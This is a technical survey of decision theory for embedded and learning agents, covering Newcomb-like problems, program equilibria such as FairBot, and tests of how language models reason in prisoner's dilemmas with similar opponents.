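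Another experiment involved real learning. One machine paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a safe world, that was all. In a risky world, the better-paying machine occasionally cost the agent 1,000. The reported losses fit a 1% chance of this on each pull and 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which machine was better, but none for whether the world was risky. Regret is how much worse the agent did than the best policy for that world:

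| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent, because it avoided the better machine almost every time. So the method protects an agent that can't estimate the risk, but a designer with even a rough estimate may prefer a Bayesian agent with a prior based on that estimate.

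Aryal and colleagues also tried Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α then read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)\,]+(1-p)$$

which increases with *p* when α is above 0.55. The agent always took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, as it should to maximise this reward. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing $2.

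We can conclude little about learning or worst cases from this result. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. It takes one box because it compares whole policies and takes into account that the prediction depends on them. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same information and options would do the same. An agent following CDT would also take one box, because it would choose its policy before the prediction is made.

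### An agent made of the same cells as its world

Limited capacity also raises the question of how an agent should use its memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (December 2025) starts with an environment that can carry out any computation and whose parts all follow the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Some patterns in the grid act as computers.

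An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some neighbouring cells carry its observations, others carry its actions, and the cells inside store its memory. The paper proves that, under a condition on where the patch's boundary lies, the agent's situation is equivalent to a familiar one in reinforcement learning, where an agent sees only part of a world with infinitely many states. The agent's memory is necessarily limited, because a finite patch can't hold the whole grid. Enlarging the patch helps, but any finite patch still leaves out almost all of the grid.

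The paper proposes that such an agent should seek interactivity, which it defines as

$$K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's observations and actions over some period, with or without the agent's past as input. An agent scores low if it repeats itself, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but learnable. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its score, and that an agent maximising a practical version of this measure does worse if it stops learning.

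In one experiment, agents observed only their own actions and tried to produce behaviour that a learning predictor could follow but a frozen one couldn't. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear activation function soon collapsed into unpredictable behaviour. Deep networks without one kept their scores up by producing slowly changing waves, and scored much higher with more layers.

The result that agents must keep learning depends on this choice of goal. The practical measure compares a predictor that learns with one that doesn't, so it is zero by definition once the predictor stops learning. The delivery robot's goal is to deliver parcels, and in a quiet enough town it might learn all it needs in a month. The limit on memory applies to the robot whatever its goal is, but the proof doesn't show that the robot should never stop learning.

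## What happens when agents can read or predict one another?

Two delivery robots cross an icy courtyard in opposite directions, each with a box of grit. Spreading the grit costs a robot 1 in lost time and saves the other robot 2. If both keep their grit, each gets 1. The first robot's payoff comes first:

| | Second robot spreads grit | Second robot keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| First robot spreads grit | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
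| First robot keeps it | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a robot cooperates by spreading its grit and defects by keeping it. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the other robot does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing their own strategy while everyone else's stays the same. Game theorists have good reason to hold the other strategies fixed, because the players choose separately. If one player could see another's choice and react to it, the reaction would count as a further move in the game. The assumption still holds when players respond to a shared signal. Traffic lights make drivers' choices highly correlated, but a driver who runs a red light doesn't expect this to change what the other drivers do.

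The robots may not satisfy this assumption. If they can read each other's code, replacing one robot's program may change what the other does, so CDT can recommend cooperation. If they only run similar software, each robot's choice is evidence about the other's but doesn't affect it, so CDT recommends defecting.

### Programs that compare their code

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and the programs read each other before they choose. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of acts, so neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

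The simplest cooperative program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea goes back at least to a 1984 paper by McAfee. If both robots' designers submit this program, each robot gets 2. If only one designer submits it, that designer's robot defects, and the other robot gets at most 1.

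This equilibrium is fragile, as Andrew Critch explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If one designer adds a comment to the code, the programs no longer match and both robots defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. For their robots to cooperate, two designers who had never met would have to write the same program character for character.

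Reading code also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Some lopsided bargains are too. For example, one robot's program could spread grit every day and the other's on a random 60% of days, with each set to defect if the other program is changed. The robots would average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4, and neither designer could gain by switching programs, because the other robot would then defect and the switcher would get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee for itself.

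A program could run its opponent's code instead of examining its wording. But if both programs do this, neither finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate 5% of the time without running its opponent, and otherwise to run its opponent and copy the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, at a program that cooperates without running its opponent. Each program above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 against this one, whereas cooperating would have earned it 2.

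### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues describe an agent called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other, and one might expect both searches to fail. Löb's theorem shows that both succeed:

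1. Let *P* be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose *P* is provable. Each FairBot can then prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and *P* is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the two programs and arithmetic, so arithmetic can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove *P*.
5. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The argument works even if the two programs have different code, such as one in Python and the other in C, as long as each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does. Löb's theorem, which gives both agents a better result here, also produced the spurious proof that led the agent to a worse result in the five-and-ten problem.

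Assuming that arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues' more cautious agent, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- its opponent cooperates with it
- its opponent defects against a program that always defects

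The unconditional cooperator fails the requirement to defect against defectors, so PrudentBot keeps its grit and gets 3. FairBot passes, but PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system to prove it. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. To be sure that no such proof exists, PrudentBot has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore checks this requirement using arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. The rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots. The payoffs are:

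| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot gets | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot gets | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against these four opponents, but not against every possible one. Someone could write a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with unconditional cooperators. FairBot would get 2 against it and PrudentBot only 1.

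Agents may still cooperate when their designers choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that a proof-based program like FairBot can form a cooperative equilibrium with one that usually simulates its opponent but occasionally cooperates without doing so.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot's search for a proof has no time limit. Suppose instead that each robot considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. To prove that its opponent cooperates, it seems a robot would have to trace the opponent's whole search, which could take far more than *k* characters to write out. The opponent has the same problem, so both robots might fail to find a proof and defect.

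Critch proved that they cooperate anyway if *k* is large enough. He used a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *P*(*k*) be the sentence "two agents with limit *k* cooperate". One can prove in arithmetic, for all *k* at once, that if *P*(*k*) has a proof within the limit, then *P*(*k*) is true. Critch's theorem turns this into a single proof that *P*(*k*) holds for every sufficiently large *k*. To apply that proof to a particular limit, an agent mostly has to write down the number. A limit of a million takes only seven digits to write, so the complete proof can fit well within it, without either agent having to follow the other's search.

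*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* calls an agent of this type DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It keeps cooperating despite code changes that would stop a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. However, even a short proof may be hard to find. A two-symbol alphabet allows about 10³⁰ strings of 100 characters, so the agent would need a better search method than checking them in order.

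Critch and colleagues later proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. This implication is trivially true if the program defects, so if the program could prove that it would defect, it could also prove the implication and would cooperate. As with the chicken rule, a program that proves only truths therefore can't prove that it will defect.

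A causal theorist can accept all these results, because a designer who submits FairBot causes the other program to find a proof and cooperate. But the approach requires each program to know the code its opponent will run, which an untrustworthy opponent might misreport. The code must also be simple enough to prove things about, and nobody can prove such things about the behaviour of a large neural network in an open-ended situation.

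### A universe that includes the agent

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies agents that know roughly how similar they are but can't read each other's code. In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google went further with a theory of agents that have to infer their similarity from experience. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe, which produces the agent's own actions as well as everything it observes. The agent gives each universe λ a weight *w*(λ) and averages their predictions:

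$$\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h)$$

Here *h* is a history of actions and percepts, and ρ(*h*) is the probability the agent gives it. The same distribution contains a self-model, ρ(*a* | *h*), which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which predicts what it will observe after that action. As in joint AIXI, the agent learns from its own actions. Having chosen *a*, it changes the weight of each universe before it sees any result:

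$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Suppose a robot considers two universes equally likely. In the generous universe, each of the two robots independently spreads its grit with probability 0.9. In the stingy universe, each does so with probability 0.1. Before choosing, the robot therefore gives the other a 0.5 chance of spreading grit. If it spreads its own, the probability that the universe is generous rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other robot spreads grit rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it keeps its own, the probability that the other spreads grit falls to 0.18. Spreading grit is worth 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 and keeping it is worth 1 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.36, so the robot spreads its grit.

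Self-AIXI would choose differently because it has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. Whatever it chose, it would still assign a probability of 0.5 to the other robot spreading grit, so spreading its own grit would be worth 1 and keeping it would be worth 2.

The robots in this example don't affect each other in either universe. Their choices are correlated only in the robot's beliefs, because it doesn't know which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues call the resemblance behind such beliefs functional similarity. Two agents can be functionally similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem.

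### The embedded best response

The agent's best policy, which the paper calls its embedded best response, is the one with the highest expected reward according to the environment model. To find it, the agent tries other policies in place of its self-model. A version that needs less computation plans only a few steps ahead and uses the self-model to predict what the agent will do after that. As the self-model learns to predict these planned choices, the agent in effect looks further ahead.

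The environment model conditions on actions, so this is a form of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues could instead have treated each action as an intervention, in which case the agent would update its beliefs only on percepts. They chose EDT because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that EDT is the correct theory of rational choice. A causal theorist regards the extra cooperation as a mistake, and EDT's fit with existing models doesn't make it correct.

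Conditioning also requires every action to have a positive probability, since otherwise the agent would divide zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume a "grain of uncertainty": ρ gives every possible history a positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to ensure this. But if the robot spreads its grit only in that universe, it will expect random events to follow spreading grit, and that expectation is a poor guide to what would happen if it chose to spread it.

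### How similar do the robots have to be?

Suppose a robot believes that the other will match its choice with probability *q*, whichever choice it makes. Cooperating is worth 2*q*, because it pays 2 if the other robot matches and 0 if it doesn't. Defecting is worth *q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$2q>3-2q,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac34$$

The robot in the last example had a *q* of 0.82, while an exact copy has a *q* of 1. Mutual cooperation yields 2 and mutual defection yields 1.

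Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that have to discover their similarity. The agents play the game repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same set of deterministic policies as its own.

Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced one player's moves so far. If the other agent is a copy, only one policy has to fit the history, but if it isn't, two have to. After a run of identical moves, the probability that the other is a copy is therefore

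$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

The agent cooperates once the probability that the other agent is a copy exceeds one half. That agrees with the threshold of three quarters for *q*, because an agent that isn't a copy may still match by chance. If non-copies match half the time, a probability of one half that the other agent is a copy gives *q* = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Suppose α is 0.1, and each of the first few rounds of mutual defection halves the share of policies that fit:

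| Rounds of mutual defection | Policies that still fit | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 47% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 64% |

Both agents defect four times and then cooperate. Each later round in which their moves match can only add to the evidence that they are copies, so they keep cooperating.

They might never start, though. Some policies defect forever against a defector, and no amount of mutual defection rules these out. If such policies have a combined probability of 0.2, *m* can't fall below 0.2, and the probability of a copy never rises above 36%. In general, the agents eventually cooperate only if

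$$\alpha>\frac{m_\infty}{1+m_\infty}$$

where *m*<sub>∞</sub> is the probability that a randomly drawn policy defects forever against a defector. With *m*<sub>∞</sub> at 0.2, α has to be more than one sixth.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor supports a high α. A universe with two copies of the same agent needs only one description of that agent, so its description is about half as long as that of a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a Solomonoff-style prior, which favours short programs, always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some pairs of agent and environment. But a universe whose other agent always defects also has a short description, because specifying "always defect" takes about as little information as specifying that the second agent is a copy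 of the first. Occam's razor therefore clearly favours copies only over complicated unrelated agents, and simple defectors keep *m*<sub>∞</sub> high.

### Equilibria between agents with linked beliefs

Nash equilibrium can't describe two agents that settle on mutual cooperation here. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is its best response according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that actually happens. The agents can still be wrong about what would follow from actions they never take.

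The main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the agents see one another's moves and know their own payoffs. If each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for any ε > 0, the agents are probably in a subjective embedded equilibrium from some time onward, up to an error of ε in their beliefs. A similar theorem covers agents that see different things and have to learn what their rewards are.

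Two robots that are certain to cooperate need some belief about what would happen if one of them defected. Conditioning doesn't supply one, because defecting has a probability of 0. Meulemans and colleagues take a series of beliefs in which both robots cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, then let ε shrink to zero. Under each of these beliefs, a robot that defects should expect the other to defect too. Their method keeps this expectation at the limit, so each robot has a reason to cooperate.

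A different series would give a different answer. If nearly all of the small probability went to one robot defecting while the other cooperated, a robot that defected should expect the other to cooperate, and defecting would be worth 3. A second concept, the embedded equilibrium, requires all the agents to share a distribution over the universes that their similarities allow, but that distribution has to come from outside the theory. Meulemans and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to logical counterfactuals, which is fair for actions that the agent thinks it might take. For an action it is certain not to take, the theory still depends on a judgement about what else would have been different.

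Agents can believe anything about actions they haven't tried, and this does more damage when they don't know their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this general setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Like the matching-pennies players who never experimented, a robot might stay on its usual route forever because it believes that leaving would show that its universe holds no further rewards. Convergence to such an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the agents are doing well. Thompson sampling can lead other Bayesian agents to abandon such beliefs, but nobody has yet adapted it to agents whose beliefs about themselves and the world are linked.

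### The reflective universal inductor

The convergence theorems require a grain of truth, meaning that the prior must include the true universe. This is harder to arrange when each hypothesis includes the agent, because the true universe contains the agent's decision procedure, which depends on its prior. Changing the prior to include the true universe may therefore change the agent's policy, and with it the universe that the prior has to include. The example with two copies avoids this difficulty because the agents end up either defecting forever or defecting for some number of rounds and then cooperating, and the prior already includes both policies.

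For the general case, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents of this type and also introduce an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This predictor averages over all programs of a certain kind, including programs that query the predictor itself. A query tests whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability greater than *p*, and the answers follow the same rules as a reflective oracle's. This definition is circular, because the predictions depend on what the programs do and the programs depend on the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one predictor still satisfies it for every prior of a suitable kind, but they don't know whether there is only one.

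Unlike a reflective oracle, the new predictor gives no weight to outputs that a program never produces, which makes it closer to Solomonoff's original theory. But it requires all the agents to share one prior, and each agent can ask only a limited number of questions before it acts, so it can't plan over an infinite future. The convergence result still holds if the agents plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

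Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead never learns to follow the best policy according to its own beliefs, even though those beliefs contain a grain of truth. The case also covers Self-AIXI and refutes Catt and colleagues' conjecture that a condition in their convergence proof holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

No computer can run either construction exactly. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations to lose the grain of truth, and leave open how much of the theory's benefit would remain. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, as in Leike and colleagues' solution, which in effect makes their predictions consistent in advance.

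### Mistaken and faked similarity

An agent can mistake a different program for a copy of itself. If the agent in the table met a program that always defects, the first four rounds would look the same as in the table, and the agent would cooperate in the fifth. It would get 0 instead of 1 in that round, learn that the other program isn't a copy, and defect from then on.

Deliberate imitation is more dangerous. An opponent could match the agent's moves for a thousand ordinary rounds and then defect when the stakes are high. The limit on a Bayesian agent's prediction losses gives little protection against this. If the true universe starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the expected total loss is at most 20 bits. That is enough for about two betrayals that the agent had given a probability of one in a thousand. The limit doesn't depend on the stakes, and the agent could lose more from one betrayal than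 it has gained from years of cooperation.

Similarity may also be misleading when neither agent is faking it. Two robots may share nearly all their code but differ in the line that controls the grit, and an observer could learn nothing about that line from a long record of matching route choices. Meulemans and colleagues prove that linked beliefs predict at least as well on average as separate ones, but they calculate this average using the agent's own prior. If its designers set the probability of copies too high, the average includes the same error. An agent that can read the other's code has better protection, because a proof that the other will cooperate doesn't depend on the other's past behaviour.

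### What a causal theorist would say

A causal theorist can object that keeping the grit is better by 1 under each of the robot's own hypotheses. In the generous universe, keeping it is worth 2.8 and spreading it is worth 1.8. In the stingy universe, the values are 1.2 and 0.2. The robot's choice can't change which universe it is in. EDT favours spreading the grit only because the robot gives the generous universe more weight when it considers spreading the grit than when it considers keeping it. The causal theorist would say that the robot is trying to get good news about its universe, as a one-boxer does in Newcomb's problem.

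Meulemans and colleagues reply that an intervention is the right model for an agent outside the system, but an embedded agent's deliberation is part of the universe's normal development. If the agent treated its action as an intervention, it would ignore evidence that its choice provides. This is a good argument for learning from one's own choices, but a weaker one for choosing an action because of what one would learn from it, since a causal theorist can also update on an action after performing it.

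Commenters have discussed how close the theory is to UDT. One concluded that it is a mathematically rigorous version of EDT for embedded agents, because the agent updates on what it observes. The agent therefore wouldn't pay in counterfactual mugging after seeing the coin land tails.

When such agents cooperate, an observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether they follow EDT or are wrong about what their actions cause. Meulemans and colleagues also describe agents that hold separate beliefs about themselves and the world, and that consider the hypothesis that the environment copies whatever they do. These agents start to cooperate when α, now the prior probability of the copying environment, exceeds the same threshold as before. Each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, but neither ever sees evidence against this because two identical agents always make the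 same choice.

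## What do learning systems and language models do in these problems?

The agents in these theorems are defined to follow a decision theory. Nobody specifies one for a neural network, so we have to study how the network is trained and how it behaves to find out which theory it follows, if any.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume that the reward for an act depends only on the situation and the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the reward can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each act. Its example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, and the careful days look better because the car has fewer accidents and loses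 only a little time. But once people know that cars of this type are always careful, they start cutting them off, and careful driving becomes much slower than the experiment suggested.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the reward that follows each act. Such a learner mostly takes the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores. Suppose it plays Newcomb's problem many times, with 5 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not what it will do in a particular round. If the learner takes one box with probability *p*, she fills the opaque box with probability *p*. Taking one box then pays 10*p* on average and taking both pays 10*p* + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

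$$p\times10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$$

| Probability of taking one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, the learner's experience favours taking both boxes, so it does this more and more often. Its earnings fall with each step, from 9.5 to 5. Always taking one box would have earned it 10.

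Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a value-based learner keeps exploring, in the long run almost always takes the act with the highest estimated value, and ends up with accurate estimates. It can then settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one where no other act would do better than the ones the policy takes, given that the learner follows that policy. A learner that stops exploring early might keep taking one box, but only because it no longer finds out what taking both boxes pays. When a learner plays against an opponent that always has the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, such a learner can therefore settle only on defection.

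The learner has so far looked like a follower of CDT, but it takes one box, as EDT recommends, if the predictor forecasts each act rather than the policy and is right 90% of the time. Taking one box then yields 9 on average, while taking both yields 5 + 1 = 6. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. When the predictor knows only the probabilities, the chance of a full box is the same whichever act the learner draws, but if she foresees the draw itself, the box is full more often when the learner takes only that box, and the learner's averages include this connection. In earlier experiments, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) found that unmodified learning algorithms came to choose the act that maximises expected utility in Newcomb's problem and the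 prisoner's dilemma.

A learner could also estimate the value of whole policies instead of acts. It would then find that a policy's value, 5 + 5*p*, rises with *p*, so it would always take one box. Aryal and colleagues cite the results on ratifiability as a reason for building their infra-Bayesian agents to evaluate policies directly.

### Learners that never settle

In the Damascus story, if Death knows the man's policy but not the result of his random draw, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. Many learners can't settle on this policy because, apart from rare exploration, they always take the act with the highest estimated value. Such a learner goes to Aleppo until enough meetings with Death have lowered Aleppo's estimated value, then switches to Damascus, and later switches back.

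A softmax learner can randomize between acts, because it gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with the act's estimated value. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a version of the problem in which escaping Death pays 10, meeting him in Damascus pays 0, and meeting him in Aleppo pays 5. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, the expected payoff is 10 − 5*x* for Aleppo and 10*x* for Damascus. These are equal when *x* is 2/3, which is also the best policy. The learners reliably found this policy if they reduced the randomness in their choices slowly enough.

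Even softmax learners can fail. Bell and colleagues prove that a broad class of them never settles on a policy in a specially constructed problem with three acts, because the learner moves away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close. They conjecture that the same happens in a simpler game of rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each sign as often as the learner does. In their simulations of this game, learners that nearly always took the best-looking act kept moving between the signs in ever longer cycles. Settling wouldn't have helped much, since the only ratifiable policy plays each sign a third of the time and averages −3, while always playing rock would draw every round and average 0.

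### From rewards to language models

It isn't clear how far these results apply to language models. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains, the second stage typically uses the predictive model only as a starting point for the policy. Developers commonly train language models by adjusting the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each act, and Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with learners of this kind.

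The reward may also depend on someone else's decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to get a high score from an overseer, who scores each act by its expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to choose its act, and the overseer may use a different one to score it. Suppose the overseer never looks inside the opaque box and calculates expected utility as CDT does. In Newcomb's original problem, taking both boxes then always scores 1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, so the agent will take both even if it follows EDT. A model trained on human ratings could acquire its raters' views about Newcomb's problem in a similar way.

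### Questions with answers and questions of attitude

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions, such as what EDT recommends in a given case, have answers that followers of every theory should accept. Others test which answer the model favours. One example is whether an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy of itself, when the copy plays second and can't see what the first agent did.

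Oesterheld wrote most of DTBench, a benchmark of this kind that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research now maintains. According to the research institute Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with agreed answers and 130 about attitudes. In one scenario, Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should buy a sleep mask. The mask would keep her from seeing the million, and EDT can recommend staying ignorant in such cases.

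Random guessing gets 40% of the agreed answers right. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, with about eight mistakes. The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends in nearly all of these cases. If such a model takes both boxes, it probably isn't because it has misunderstood the argument for taking one.

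The attitude questions have no agreed answers, but the 2024 work found that more capable models tended to be more favourable to EDT. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes a decision theory evaluation as part of its alignment assessment.

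In this dataset, "favourable to EDT" mostly means "opposed to CDT". According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, only a few of the questions, such as those based on Parfit's hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging, separate EDT from updateless theories. The dataset also has very few problems like the smoking lesion, because defenders of EDT deny that it recommends not smoking in realistic versions. Cooper reviewed the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Excluding 16 that also tested something else, there were 17. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so most of the model's departures from EDT were also departures from FDT. In one of them, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, which neither FDT nor EDT with the tickle defence recommends. The model seems to lean towards a family of answers without consistently applying any one theory.

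The models' answers may come from arguments they have read. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in which every major model took one box in Newcomb's problem and chose to smoke in the smoking lesion, the combination FDT recommends. The post suggests that people who write about decision theory online, for instance on the forum LessWrong, may favour these answers more than people in general do. It also suggests that these positions are easier to reach by reasoning in words. The wording of the question also matters. One commenter on the DTBench results reported that Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think, so its first answer may have been partly a report of expert opinion.

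If capable models are better at finding the strongest argument, the trend towards EDT might count as evidence for EDT. But newer models also differ from older ones in their training text, and some may have learned from the output of other models, either of which could also explain the trend.

### Telling a model how similar its opponent is

In August 2026 Kundu and colleagues tested how models act in a game, rather than which theory they favour. They told each model to maximise its own points in the same prisoner's dilemma as the robots with the grit, where each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. They also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage, and that the other agent could see this figure too. The percentage ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten answers at each step.

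| Model | Similarity not mentioned | Similarity given |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Defects | Defects at 0%, always cooperates from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Defects | Cooperates most at 80% similarity (in 70% of answers), never at 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o | Mixes | Mixes, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

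With ten answers per step, a cooperation rate near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The small differences between models may be noise, but a switch from never cooperating to always cooperating is too large to be noise.

The models' written reasoning shows why many of them switched where they did. They often treated the similarity score *b* as the probability that the other agent would follow their own choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. This threshold is equivalent to the robots' threshold of three quarters, because an agent that doesn't follow the choice can still happen to make the same one.

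Kundu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the payoffs. Multiplying them all by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at one half, and the models' choices barely changed. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and the reward for defecting against a cooperator to 6 lowers the threshold to one fifth, and raising them to 10 and 11 lowers it to one tenth. In these versions, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10% to 30%. When Gemini reasoned for longer, its switch in the original game also became sharper, closer to the sharp switch that the calculation implies.

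A second model read the reasoning and classified the justifications. Maximising the model's own payoff was important throughout, and concern for the total payoff was rare. At high similarity, up to 96% of the explanations relied on the idea that similar agents would reach the same decision. The models that cooperated therefore mostly did so to earn themselves more points, which is how an agent following EDT would reason. GPT-5.4 mini instead gave the causal argument that defecting is better whatever the other agent does, so two agents that reason alike will both defect.

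At a similarity of 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes defected for the causal reason and sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. It is hard to say that a model like this has a decision theory, because it can produce the arguments for both sides, and the one it acts on can vary between attempts.

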